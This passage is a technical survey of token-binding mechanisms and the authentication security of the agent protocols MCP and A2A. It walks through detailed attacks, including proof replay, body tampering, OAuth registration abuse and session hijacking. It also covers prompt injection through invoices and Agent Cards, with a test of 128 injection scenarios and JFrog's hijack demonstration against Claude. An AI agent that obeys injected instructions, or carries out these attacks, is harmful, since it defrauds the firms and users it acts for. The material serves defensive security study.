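Microsoft kept Token Binding in its Edge browser for several more years. Eric Lawrence, who managed Edge's networking features, describes the difficulties in *Protecting Auth Tokens* (2023). Chrome's version had stored the private keys in an ordinary file next to the cookies, so malware could steal both. The obvious alternative was a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that holds keys and does not release them, but some of these chips were so slow that a page could take dozens of seconds to load. Edge instead kept the keys in a protected area of Windows, and only for sites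 an administrator had listed.

Many web servers did not support Token Binding. It also failed wherever a firm inspected its employees' encrypted traffic, because the inspecting proxy splits one connection into two with different handshakes. Lawrence notes that such proxies are most common in the tightly regulated firms that most wanted the protection. Microsoft removed Token Binding in Edge 130. Chrome has since experimented with Device Bound Session Credentials, which let a website require proof that the browser still holds a securely stored key.

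### FIDO UAF: what happens when binding is optional

Other standards had planned to rely on Token Binding, including the FIDO Alliance's Universal Authentication Framework (UAF). In UAF, users log in without a password by having their device sign a random challenge from the server. The device can also sign data about the TLS connection, but UAF doesn't require it. The FIDO Alliance's *Tech Note Token Binding* explains that Token Binding was optional mainly because its specification was unfinished and few products supported it yet.

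Golaszewski and colleagues examined the consequences of this choice by modelling UAF's registration and login with several types of binding, and with none. They used a program to search for every essentially different way the exchange could run, and found that M can move a challenge from its own session with B into a session with P. P's device signs the challenge, M returns the signature to B, and B accepts M as P. Needham and Schroeder's public-key protocol had a similar flaw 42 years earlier.

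Any one of three weaknesses is enough for a version of the attack:

- The two sides can leave the binding out.
- B may continue even if the binding is wrong, for example because P's connection ended at a proxy.
- B may use a binding correctly and still not tie its challenge to it in a way that P can check.

Third, and least obviously, UAF's bindings identify the client or the server but not the particular connection between them, so a value from one session can be reused in another with the same endpoint. A newer binding, TLS-exporter, does identify the connection, but UAF does not officially support it.

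The researchers showed that the attack worked outside the model by carrying it out against eBay's open-source UAF server, which the FIDO Alliance had certified even though it used no channel binding. They reported the problem in August 2023 and received no reply, and eBay seems to have abandoned the software. In September 2025, the FIDO Alliance listed 508 certified implementations. Nobody has published how many of them require channel binding.

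### Certificate-bound tokens

In *mutual TLS*, P presents a certificate as well as B, and signs part of the handshake with the matching private key. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, also known as RFC 8705, use this to bind tokens:

1. P opens a mutual TLS connection to the authorisation server and asks for a token.
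2. The server puts a digest of P's certificate into the token, in a field called `x5t#S256`.
3. P opens a mutual TLS connection to B with the same certificate and sends the token.
4. B computes the digest of the certificate it saw in the handshake and compares it with the one in the token.

If M steals P's token, it can also copy P's certificate, which is public, but it cannot complete the handshake without P's private key. For the same reason, M's catalogue service cannot pass P's token on to B. The connection also protects the whole request, including the order to pay 120 euros, up to the point where TLS ends.

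That point may be a load balancer in front of B's payment program. The load balancer then has to tell the program which certificate P used, and Campbell and colleagues leave the method to the operator. If the load balancer adds the certificate to the request as a header, and M can reach the payment program directly, M can write the header itself.

B must also decide in advance to ask for certificates, because the handshake is over before B sees the token. When P renews its certificate, its existing tokens stop working and it has to get new ones. In a browser, a request for a certificate usually opens an intrusive selection window, which is one reason mutual TLS never caught on for ordinary websites. P is a payment agent on a server, so it doesn't have this problem.

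P should check that its token is bound. If P has registered for certificate-bound tokens but asks for one over an ordinary connection, the authorisation server may refuse the request or issue an unbound token.

### DPoP: a new proof for every request

Where mutual TLS is impractical, P can put the proof in the request itself. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, or RFC 9449, describe how. P generates a key pair and proves that it holds the private key when it asks for a token. The authorisation server then includes a digest of the public key in the token. Leaving out a few fields, the token for the running example contains:

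```
{
  "sub": "firm-17",
  "aud": "https://b.example",
  "exp": 1796466600,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "<digest of P's public key>" }
}
```

The name `cnf` stands for confirmation, and `jkt` is the digest that B will use to confirm the sender's key. To pay the supplier, P sends B this request:

```
POST /pay
Host: b.example
Authorization: DPoP <the token>
DPoP: <the proof>

{"amount": 120, "account": "4471"}
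```

The proof is a small JSON object that P makes for this one request and signs with its private key. Decoded, it has a header and a body:

```
{ "typ": "dpop+jwt", "alg": "ES256", "jwk": "<P's public key>" }

{ "jti": "q7Lw2ZkR9d0TnB4x",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://b.example/pay",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "ath": "<digest of the token>" }
```

B verifies the signature with the public key in the header. Anyone can generate a key and sign with it, so B also compares each field with something it knows independently.

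| Field | Meaning | What B compares it with | Misuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| `jwk` | Public key | The digest `cnf.jkt` in the token | A proof that M signed with its own key |
| `htm` | HTTP method | The method of this request | Using a proof for reading data to make a payment |
| `htu` | Address, without the query after a question mark | The address that received the request | Using the proof at another server or for another function |
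| `iat` | Time of creation | B's clock | Late replay |
| `jti` | Random identifier | Identifiers B has already accepted, if it stores them | Replay while the proof is still recent |
| `ath` | Digest of the token | The token in this request | Combining the proof with a different token of P's |

The last row matters if P works for two firms and uses one key for both. Without `ath`, M could take a proof that P made for the first firm's token and attach it to the second firm's token, and the wrong firm would pay.

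### Four things M can try

Suppose M has only the token, perhaps from a stolen database. B rejects the token if no proof comes with it. If M makes a proof with its own key, B rejects that too, because the key doesn't match `cnf.jkt`. M can also relabel the token as an ordinary bearer token. A server that supports DPoP must refuse this, but Fett and colleagues acknowledge that an older server would probably accept it, because it ignores fields it does not support. They present this as a convenience for firms that upgrade their servers gradually, but until a server is upgraded, M can probably use the token there without the sender's key.

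Next, M copies both the token and the proof and resends the request a few seconds later. Every field is correct, so B can recognise the copy only by its repeated `jti`. The standard allows B to store these identifiers but does not require it. If B does not store them, it pays the supplier again each time M resends the request, until the proof is too old for B to accept.

A copied proof does not work at another address. Suppose P uses the same token for B and for M's catalogue service. M receives a valid token and proof, but if it forwards them to B, B rejects the proof because it contains the catalogue's address. DPoP therefore prevents token redirect even if the issuer forgot to name an audience. However, the check ignores everything after the question mark in an address. If B took orders in the form `/pay?amount=120&account=4471`, M could change the account number without invalidating the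 proof.

Finally, M intercepts P's request before it reaches B, replaces account 4471 with 9999 and forwards it. The method, address, time, identifier and token are unchanged. The `jti` is new to B, so a replay store doesn't help, and B pays M. Fett and colleagues deliberately left the body out of the proof to keep DPoP simple, and rely on TLS to protect it. M therefore has to be somewhere TLS doesn't cover, such as a compromised load balancer or gateway. OAuth 1.0 had the same gap for orders sent as JSON.

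If M can run code on P's machine, it can sign new proofs there, even if the key is in protected hardware. M can also sign proofs with future dates and copy them elsewhere to use later. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who makes proofs on a monitored computer and uses them from an unmonitored one. With the field `ath`, these proofs work only with a token that already existed when they were signed, and only until it expires. B can prevent M from saving proofs for later by requiring each one to contain an unpredictable nonce that B recently issued. P then sometimes needs an extra exchange to get a nonce, although B can include the next one in its answer to the current request.

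Such a nonce also stops the fast-clock attack that Gong described in 1992, because B can judge freshness by the age of its own nonce instead of by P's clock.

### How large the replay store must be

B can delete an identifier once the proof that contained it is too old to be accepted. The number it must hold at any time is therefore at most

identifiers = requests per second × (maximum age + clock allowance)

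The clock allowance is how far ahead of B's clock a proof's timestamp may be. A proof dated one minute ahead stays valid for one minute longer after B receives it, so the allowance adds to the time B must store the proof's identifier. If B accepts proofs up to five minutes old and allows one minute for fast clocks, that time is 360 seconds. Storing a 32-byte digest of each identifier and an 8-byte expiry time takes 40 bytes per request.

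| Requests per second | Age plus allowance | Identifiers held | Memory for the data alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 360 seconds | 3,600 | 144 kB |
| 1,000 | 360 seconds | 360,000 | 14.4 MB |
| 1,000 | 40 seconds | 40,000 | 1.6 MB |
| 100,000 | 360 seconds | 36 million | 1.44 GB |

A real database may need several times as much space, but even then the data in the third row would fit on a cheap phone. Size is not a good reason for an ordinary payment service to leave out the store. Storing digests also stops M from filling the memory with very long identifiers.

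Coordinating this check across machines is harder. If B runs on four machines that do not share their records, each can accept the same proof once, and the supplier receives 480 euros. The machines need a shared store that checks for an identifier and records it in a single step, because otherwise two copies that arrive at the same moment may both pass. Large services had this difficulty with OAuth 1.0's nonces, and Fett and colleagues concede that strict checking may not always be feasible.

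A replay store also doesn't stop P from paying twice by mistake. If B's response gets lost and P tries again, P is supposed to make a new proof with a new `jti`, so B sees two valid requests. To recognise the second as a repeat, B needs an order number in the request body, and something has to protect that body.

### HTTP Message Signatures: covering the body

*HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421; Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) lets P choose which parts of a request to sign. Richer had complained in 2010 about the trouble that OAuth 1.0's signatures caused. The new standard defines a canonical encoding for each part, so the signature stays valid after harmless changes such as a proxy reordering the headers.

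The standard has no direct way to sign the body. P instead puts a digest of the body into a header called `Content-Digest` and signs that header:

```
POST /pay
Host: b.example
Authorization: DPoP <the token>
Content-Digest: sha-256=:<digest of the order>:
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@target-uri"
    "authorization" "content-digest");
    created=1796464800;nonce="83127";keyid="agent-p"
Signature: sig1=:<the signature>:

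{"amount": 120, "account": "4471"}
```

The list in brackets names the signed parts, which here are the method, the full address including any query, the token and the digest. The signature also covers the list itself and the values after it. If M changes the account number, the body's digest no longer matches the one in the header. If M then corrects the header, the signature check fails.

B has to check both the signature and the digest. If it verifies the signature but never computes the digest of the body it received, M can replace the order without changing the header. This mistake resembles the one in ruby-saml.

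P chooses which parts of a message to sign, so a valid signature alone guarantees very little. Backman and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the signature covers no part of the message, so M can attach it to any request. B therefore needs a fixed list of the parts that the signature on every payment request must cover. B must also check that the signature comes from an expected signer, because M can add its own valid signature to P's message. Developers sometimes switch verification off while debugging and forget to switch it back on. Valid messages pass whether or not verification is on, so B's tests should include messages with bad signatures.

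If the sender signs the body and a proxy compresses the order on the way, the digest changes and B rejects a genuine request. A firm could also add a digest of the body to its DPoP proofs, which the standard permits, but B would have to know to check the extra field.

### Web Bot Auth and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Two designs use HTTP Message Signatures to let websites recognise agents. Web Bot Auth is a draft standard promoted by Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic. An agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address, and the agent signs its requests so that a site can distinguish it from a program that copies its name. The signature covers the site's host name, its own creation and expiry times, a key identifier, a label for the signature's purpose and, if the agent sends it, the header that gives the location of the keys. A nonce is optional.

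This is enough to show a news site which company's agent is visiting, but not to protect a payment, because the required signed fields include neither the page nor the body of the request. M can copy the signature from one request and attach it to a different request to the same site until the signature expires. A site that needs more protection has to require agents to sign more parts of the request.

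Visa published its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 so that shops could distinguish customers' shopping agents from hostile bots. It builds on Web Bot Auth, but the signature also covers the page's path. The signature's label shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, the nonce is compulsory, and the signature is valid for only a few minutes. The body carries customer and payment information as separately signed objects. These contain the same nonce as the main signature, so M cannot combine P's signature with payment data from another visit.

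The main signature still doesn't cover the body. If the shop's order form contains a delivery address that none of the signed objects repeats, M can change the address wherever it can alter the request. This is Rescorla and Korver's cut-and-paste attack again. A shop can prevent it by also requiring a signed digest of the body.

### Audience injection: the attacker supplies the name

Every design so far assumes that P knows whom it is addressing. Pedram Hosseyni, Ralf Küsters and Tim Würtele of the University of Stuttgart found a way to make P sign a statement addressed to the wrong server. They discovered it while analysing a related login standard and disclosed it to the OAuth working group in January 2025, according to *JWT Client Auth Updates* (2026), a draft from the IETF, which maintains OAuth.

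The attack concerns how P identifies itself to an authorisation server. P can do this by signing a short statement that contains its own name, an expiry time and the audience. The older standards were ambiguous about the audience, so P could use either the server's official identifier or the address where the server issues tokens. P learns these addresses from a description that each server publishes about itself.

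Suppose P uses an honest authorisation server A and one that M runs. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security BCP* (Würtele, 2025) assumes this situation for such attacks. P has the same key and client name at both servers. M can give P the same name because P's name at A is not secret and M assigns the names at its own server.

1. M publishes a description in which the address for issuing tokens is A's. Another address, where P is to register the details of a login before it starts, is M's own.
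2. P sends the login details to M's address, with a signed statement to identify itself. As the audience, P writes the token address from M's description, which is A's.
3. M forwards the statement to A.
4. A finds P's valid signature, a recent time and its own address, and accepts M as P.

M can now ask A for any token that P is allowed to obtain in its own name. P followed the standard and named a recipient in its statement, as Abadi and Needham advised, but M chose which recipient P named.

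DPoP does not prevent this. M can generate its own key pair, and unless A has tied P to a particular key, A will bind the new token to M's key. Mutual TLS would stop M if A required it to identify clients, because M could not complete the handshake as P.

To remove the ambiguity, IETF's *Updates to Audience Values for ASs* (2025) requires P to write the server's official identifier as the only audience, and the server to reject anything else. P must also check that the identifier in a server's description belongs to the address from which P fetched it, since M could otherwise put A's identifier in its own description. A new type label marks the statement as one that identifies a client, so that a server does not confuse it with another signed object. IETF's *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security BCP* (2026), still a draft in July 2026, adds the attack to the general security advice for OAuth. Servers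 that still accept the old values remain exposed, and strict servers will reject agents that have not yet been updated.

### EPOP: beyond HTTP

DPoP's fields describe web requests, but agents also communicate through systems such as Kafka and MQTT, which pass messages through a central broker. These messages have no HTTP method to compare with `htm`. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026) proposes a more general format called EPOP. EPOP puts the token inside the proof and signs the two as one object. It replaces DPoP's method and address fields with general fields for the action and the target.

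DPoP sends its proof in a separate header, and many gateways delete headers they do not recognise, so the proof can be lost. EPOP avoids this by sending a single object. It also requires a replay store that keeps each identifier for at least the proof's lifetime plus the allowance for clock differences, as in the calculation above.

The draft makes the fields for the target and the action optional. If P leaves them out, M may be able to use a captured object at any other service that accepts the token. None of the fields covers the message body, which matters when a broker handles every message.

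In EPOP, Ambekar replaces the server's nonce with a value that P computes from its public key, the time, the proof's identifier and an optional number that the server publishes. This saves an exchange of messages, but all the inputs are public or chosen by the sender. If M briefly controls P's machine, M can compute next week's values and sign proofs with them. Those proofs will work until the server changes its published number or the token expires. In DPoP, an unpredictable nonce from the server prevents this. EPOP was an individual proposal from an engineer at eBay in July 2026, so its design may change.

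### A test against prompt injection

All these mechanisms check whether P sent a request, but not why. In a *prompt injection*, M hides instructions in something that P reads, such as an invoice, and P's language model follows them. P itself then writes the fraudulent request and signs it with its own key.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested how much key binding helps in this situation. In each of 128 invented scenarios involving files, calendars, emails and payments, a model read material containing a malicious instruction and chose its next action. The test system recorded that choice and submitted the same request under four arrangements: a bearer token with broad permissions, a token limited to the actions and resources the task needed, a DPoP-bound token with the same limits, and a separate program that enforced the limits. Because the request was always the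 same, any difference in the outcome came from the arrangement and not from variation in the model's choices.

The DPoP implementation first had to pass eight test cases defined in advance, and it passed all of them. The cases were a valid request, an action outside the permissions, a stolen token without the key, a proof with the wrong key, a replayed proof, a wrong method, a wrong address and a wrong token digest. None of the cases changed the request body, a change that a standard DPoP proof would not have detected.

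With broad permissions, the service carried out 1,649 harmful requests from 6,374 valid decisions. The rate ranged from 8.9% for one model to 37.8% for another. With narrow permissions it carried out none, with or without DPoP. Hagverdiyev points out that a correctly enforced limit should produce this result. The researcher set the limits knowing in advance what each task required, whereas a real firm would have to work them out for itself.

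The five models ran on a local computer and had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often the much larger models of late 2026 would obey injected instructions. The finding about DPoP depends far less on the model, because any agent that follows an injected instruction still has its key and can produce a valid proof.

Narrow permissions can also fail to stop an agent from repeating a permitted action. In an earlier pilot, an agent made a legitimate payment twice, and the limits allowed it because both the action and the payee were permitted. If P had signed each request with a fresh proof, B would have found both valid.

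## 2024 to 2026: what MCP and A2A check about an agent's identity

P can prove that it holds a key only if B can request and check the proof. A firm that writes both agents can choose any method, but agents from different firms depend on shared protocols. Two protocols now in wide use are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other.

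### MCP: from no authentication to OAuth

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. An application such as a chat program or a code editor contains an MCP client, which connects to MCP servers that offer tools. If B is an MCP server with a tool called `pay`, P's client sends it a call like this:

```
{ "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "pay",
              "arguments": { "amount": 120, "account": "4471" } } }
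```

Nothing in the call identifies its sender. That hardly matters if the server is a program that the application starts on the same machine, which is the use Anthropic first had in mind. But anyone who can reach a remote server over the network can send it calls.

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace how the MCP specification was revised to catch up with remote use. The table adds the latest revision to their account.

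| Revision | Main change | What M can still try |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No required authentication | Call any tool on a server it can reach |
| 26 March 2025 | OAuth for remote servers | Present a token that P obtained for another server |
| 18 June 2025 | Each token works at one server, which must not pass it on | Steal a token for B and use it at B |
| 25 November 2025 | A new preferred way for clients to register | The same |
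| 28 July 2026 | No protocol sessions | The same |

MCP uses OAuth 2.1, a draft that combines OAuth 2.0 with later security advice. When the firm approves P's access, the authorisation server sends a short-lived *authorisation code* through the user's browser, and P exchanges the code for a token. Because M might intercept the code on the way, MCP requires PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). P generates a random value v, sends only its digest H(v) at the start, and reveals v when it exchanges the code, so M can't use the code without v.

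Since June 2025, MCP has also required P to name the token's audience in the `resource` field when requesting it, and B to check that audience. If B needs a bank's service to carry out the payment, it must get its own token from the bank's authorisation server instead of forwarding P's. Otherwise the bank might mistake the request for B's own, or assume that B had already checked the token.

These rules have two gaps. First, P must name the server even if the authorisation server doesn't support that field. P may then receive a token that names no recipient, and B needs another way to tell whom the token is for. Second, the Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules are optional, so a developer can publish a remote server without any authentication and still comply.

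### Bearer tokens remain the rule

MCP's June 2025 rules require clients to send their tokens in an `Authorization: Bearer` header. MCP's own text doesn't mention DPoP or certificate-bound tokens, and it neither requires nor recommends tying a token to a key. It requires secure storage and recommends short lifetimes to protect against token theft. Authorisation servers must also rotate the refresh tokens of clients that can't keep a secret, such as programs on a user's laptop. For everything else, MCP refers developers to OAuth 2.1's security practices.

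A firm that controls both ends can go further and bind tokens to a key that the client holds. Certificate-bound tokens use the same `Bearer` label, so P and B could adopt them and keep the prescribed header. DPoP uses its own label, which a strict MCP server may reject.

*Key Changes*, the Model Context Protocol's official list of changes for the July 2026 revision, does not include key-bound tokens. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes six changes to authorisation, which mostly clarify how existing OAuth practice applies to MCP. For example, if an authorisation server identifies itself in its response, P must check that this is the server it meant to use. P must also keep the credentials from each authorisation server separate and never use them at another. If P also has a separate signing key for each server, the audience injection attack fails, because server A won't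 accept a signature made with the key that P uses at M's server. None of the six changes stops a thief who copies a token for B from a log and presents it to B.

### CVE-2025-6515: a memory address as a session ID

Until July 2026, an MCP server could give each client a session ID to link the requests in a conversation. The token was meant to show who was calling. A flaw in oatpp-mcp, which turns applications written with the C++ framework Oat++ into MCP servers, shows the risk of relying on the session ID alone.

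JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) comes from the security researchers who discovered it. The server used an older type of MCP connection, in which the client keeps one connection open for answers and sends its requests over others:

1. P → server: open a connection for answers
2. Server → P: send your requests to `/message/94230518`
3. P → server, at that address: request
4. Server → P, over the open connection: answer

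The number in the address is the session ID. MCP's newer connection rules require it to be unique and hard to guess. oatpp-mcp instead used the location in the computer's memory where it kept the session's data. When a session ends, the program frees that memory and may soon use the same location for another session. M exploits this as follows:

1. M opens and closes many sessions and writes down their IDs.
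2. P opens a session, and the server gives it one of the IDs on M's list.
3. M sends its own requests to P's address.
4. The server treats them as P's requests and sends the answers to P.

M doesn't see the answers, so this attack is better suited to misleading P than to stealing data. Suppose the server is a directory of suppliers and P asks for its supplier's account number. M uses P's session to ask for the account number of a company that M has registered in the directory. If P mistakes the answer to M's request for the answer to its own, it will order B to pay 120 euros to M. Even if P's signature covers the amount, the account, the recipient, the time and a nonce, B will have no reason to refuse.

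P's client should ignore responses to requests it didn't send. It matches each response to a request by `id`, but many clients count up from a low number, so M can send many requests with low `id`s until one matches. JFrog demonstrated the attack with a Claude client and a test server that recommended Python packages. When a user asked for an image-processing package, Claude presented the one the attacker had requested.

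JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025) rates the flaw medium (6.8 out of 10) and offers no mitigation. The attack works only if M can reach the server over the network and the server uses the older connection type.

JFrog recommends that servers generate session IDs with at least 128 random bits and that clients number their requests unpredictably. M then can't guess an ID, but it can still use one it finds, for example in a server log that records web addresses. A server that uses MCP's authorisation can prevent this too, because P has to send its token with every request, even within a session, and the server can check that the token belongs to whoever opened the session. Many servers apparently don't make this kind of check. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues, who found that MCP servers commonly reuse a stored authorisation for later calls without checking who is calling.

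### The July 2026 revision: handles instead of sessions

The revision of 28 July 2026 removed protocol sessions and the header that carried their IDs. Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and the client should also give its name. M can give P's name instead of its own, so the name is useful for statistics but not for authentication.

A server that needs to remember something between calls now creates a *handle*, which the client passes back as an ordinary argument, such as `"basket": "b-5521"`. The protocol no longer has a standard session ID that developers can mistake for proof of identity, but they can make the same mistake with a handle. If the server opens the basket for anyone who presents `b-5521`, M only has to learn that string to open it too. The older connection type that oatpp-mcp used is now formally deprecated but remains in the specification,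 and the protocol's new policy keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months.

Another change makes accidental repetition more likely. Clients could previously resume an answer after a connection broke, but the Model Context Protocol now requires them to send the request again with a new ID. If B had already paid when the connection broke, it may pay again unless the order has its own number, as with retries under DPoP.

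### A2A and its Agent Cards

Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. Version 1.0, the first stable version, came out in March 2026, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *A2A protocol surpasses 150 organizations lands in major cloud platforms* reports that more than 150 organisations had adopted the protocol by its first anniversary.

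Before P can give B a task, it has to find out where B is and how to talk to it. B publishes this information in an *Agent Card*, which the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines as a JSON document describing an agent's identity, capabilities, skills, address and authentication requirements. P fetches the card from a standard place on B's website. Shortened, it might look like this:

```
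{ "name": "Payment agent B",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "https://b.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0" } ],
  "securitySchemes": { ... },
  "skills": [ { "id": "pay", "name": "Pay an invoice" } ],
  "signatures": [ { "protected": "...", "signature": "..." } ] }
```

The card is an attractive target because P reads it before having any other reason to trust B. In *shadowing*, M copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that P sends its orders to M. M can also hide instructions in the card's descriptions, and P's language model may read and follow them. In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) advises treating every card as untrusted input. *Card Signing*, from the documentation of the agent-building framework AG2, points out that M could also remove an authentication requirement from the card.

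Version 1.0 sets out exactly how to sign a card:

1. B converts the card, without its signatures, to a canonical encoding with a fixed order of fields and no optional spaces.
2. B signs the result and adds the signature to the card, with a header that identifies the key and can give a web address for fetching it.
3. P repeats the conversion, gets the public key and verifies the signature.

If M changes the address in B's card, the signature no longer matches. But M can also write its own card in B's name, sign it with its own key, and put the address of its own key list in the header. That signature will be valid, so P must know from another source which keys belong to B's operator. Ghumare likewise notes that a signature protects the card's contents, but P still has to decide whether to trust the signer. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* adds that P's operator needs rules for which signers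 and algorithms to accept, and for what to do when a signer withdraws a key or card.

Under the specification, an agent may sign its card, and a client should verify the signature if there is one. M can therefore change a card and delete its signature, leaving P with nothing to verify. P is safe from this only if it refuses unsigned cards. The Python library for A2A can report a missing signature as an error only if the developer calls the verification function. In AG2, too, developers have to turn on card signing and card verification separately.

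### A signed card does not sign the messages

Once P has accepted B's card, it sends its order to the address given there:

```
POST /a2a/message:send
Authorization: Bearer <token>

{ "message": {
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "messageId": "msg-91",
    "parts": [ { "text": "pay 120 euros to account 4471" } ] } }
```

B's signature on its card covers none of this. B may have signed the card months earlier, before P existed. The card helps P recognise B, but B has only the token to recognise P. P may have a signed card too, but nothing in this request connects the order to the key that signed P's card. If M controls a gateway where TLS ends, it can change the account number or use the token for an order of its own, even if both agents have signed their cards.

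The same gateway can resend the whole request. According to an unofficial wiki page, ai-era.pages.dev's *A2A Protocol*, version 1.0 of the specification has no section on replay, and implementers have to add timestamps and nonces themselves. The specification also prescribes no algorithm for signing cards and no way to prove authority across a chain of agents, according to the same page. B could record each `messageId` to detect replays, but no signature covers the ID, so M can change `msg-91` to `msg-92` and B will treat the copy as a new order.

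A2A also lets B send messages to P. For a long task, P can give B a web address where B reports progress, along with a secret that B includes in each report. The specification allows B to deliver a report more than once, so P will sometimes receive legitimate duplicates. If P ships goods when it receives the report "payment complete", it has to check first whether it has already shipped the goods for that payment. Anyone who learns the secret may also be able to forge reports, so Ghumare recommends a different secret for each task.

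A2A is stricter about identifiers than oatpp-mcp was. Knowing a task's ID should not be enough to read the task, and a server must list only the tasks that the authenticated caller is allowed to see. The server should also give the same response whether a task doesn't exist or belongs to someone else, so that M can't find real IDs by trying different ones.

Version 1.0 also covers agents that need further permission in the middle of a task. B can pause and ask P for a credential or a person's approval, and P may have to pass the request to the agent that gave it the task. The credential should go directly to the agent that asked for it, over a separate channel, because if it came back along the same chain, every agent in the chain could read and reuse it. B must not assume that it may use the credential for later messages in the same task.

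### How deployed MCP servers authenticate their callers

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues published the first large measurement of authentication on remote MCP servers. They searched two indexes of internet-connected machines, FOFA and Shodan, for signs of MCP and found 28,715 candidates. They sent MCP's opening message to each candidate and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. In a random sample of 100 of these, they found one that was not an MCP server.

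| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The first row is probably less serious than it sounds, because most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One server, which its owner had meant for internal use, let anyone read more than 5,000 records from a company's customer database, including names, phone numbers and addresses. The search also missed servers behind firewalls and some large hosting services, so the 40% applies only to servers these indexes can find.

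For the second part of the study, the researchers needed servers where a new client could register automatically. Of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, 1,118 offered this. After removing duplicates, servers that failed, and servers they couldn't access, they had 119 left. They connected to these with their own accounts, recorded the login traffic, and sent altered requests to see which ones the servers would accept. A program flagged 379 possible flaws, and the researchers rejected 54 after checking by hand.

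Every one of the 119 servers had at least one flaw:

| Flaw | Servers | What M can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any return address | 114 | Have authorisation codes sent to itself |
| Server does not insist on proper PKCE | 81 | Use a code it has intercepted |
| Approval page does not show the return address | 72 | Hide from the user where the code will go |
| Server does not check the return address strictly | 28 | Replace a genuine client's return address |
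| Server accepts client names that nobody registered | 12 | Pose as a familiar application |
| PKCE is missing between the MCP server and the service behind it | 12 | Use a code it has intercepted there |
| Return address sits in an unprotected field | 7 | Edit the field and redirect the code |
| Codes work more than once | 6 | Use an old code again |
| Login requests lack an unpredictable check value | 3 | Make a user's client accept a login that M started |

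These counts add up to 335, although Zhou and colleagues give a total of 325. The difference is too small to affect their conclusions.

In the most common flaw, M registers a client called "Invoice Assistant" at B's authorisation server, with a return address that M controls. M then sends the firm's accountant a link to the genuine login page. The accountant logs in and approves the request, and the server sends the code to M, who exchanges it for a token. PKCE doesn't help, because M started the exchange and knows v. DPoP wouldn't help either, because the server would tie the token to M's key. The server issued the token to M for the right audience, so M didn't have to steal it.

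The figure of 114 partly reflects a design choice. Open registration lets P connect to a server whose operator doesn't know about it, and MCP recommended supporting it for much of 2025. The last safeguard is then for the accountant to notice that the request is suspicious, but 72 of the servers didn't show where the code would go. The July 2026 revision deprecates open registration in favour of naming each client by a web address where its developer publishes its details. M can still publish a client under its own address, but not under another developer's.

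The rates also can't be generalized to all MCP servers. The researchers tested about 5% of the servers with OAuth, and chose only ones with automatic registration, the feature in which the most common flaw occurs. Strict company access controls kept them from testing another 316 servers, which may well be better protected. Similar faults also occur outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study, OAuch, which found that 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed.

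Since June 2025, MCP has forbidden servers to accept tokens meant for other servers, but none of the nine tests checked for this. The researchers stopped before taking over any real user's account, so they measured opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks. Their reports led to nine entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, seven of them for open registration.

### Comparing protocols by attack and by specification

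In *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) compared A2A with two other agent protocols: CORAL, which handles payments through a blockchain, and the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP). They ran 50 attack trials against the official CORAL server and 50 against their own simulation of ACP, and assessed A2A from published literature.

The CORAL server had a fault similar to the one in oatpp-mcp. In all 50 trials, an attacker who knew a session's ID could connect to that session with an invalid key and read the traffic. An invented agent name worked just as well. The server did reject every altered or replayed message, because each message had to belong to an open connection that it had verified. But this protection is limited, since the server would open such a connection for someone with the wrong key.

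Repeated successful attacks on one program are strong evidence that this version has the fault, but they don't show how many deployed servers have it. The ACP results are harder to interpret because the researchers deliberately set their simulation to check signatures only partially, as they believe many operators do. Altered and replayed messages got through, which confirms that optional signatures don't protect anyone who leaves them off, but the experiment doesn't establish how often operators do so.

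Louck and colleagues also combined their findings into a score, where higher is worse. A2A scored 12, ACP 9 and CORAL 7. This ranking deserves little weight because it adds results from a real server, a simulation and a literature review as if they were equivalent, and half of CORAL's 14 entries are theoretical. The work also predates A2A 1.0.

In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) compared MCP and A2A with two other protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), mainly by studying their designs. They rated the likelihood and impact of twelve weaknesses from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two ratings. MCP and Agora generally scored as riskier than A2A. ANP did best on identity because it gives every agent a cryptographic identifier.

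This method can show that a protocol's rules don't require a certain check, even before anyone has deployed the protocol. It can't show whether developers add the check anyway, and its results go out of date when the rules change. For instance, the comparison from February 2026 treats Agent Cards as unsigned, although an optional signature field already existed and version 1.0 specified its use a month later.

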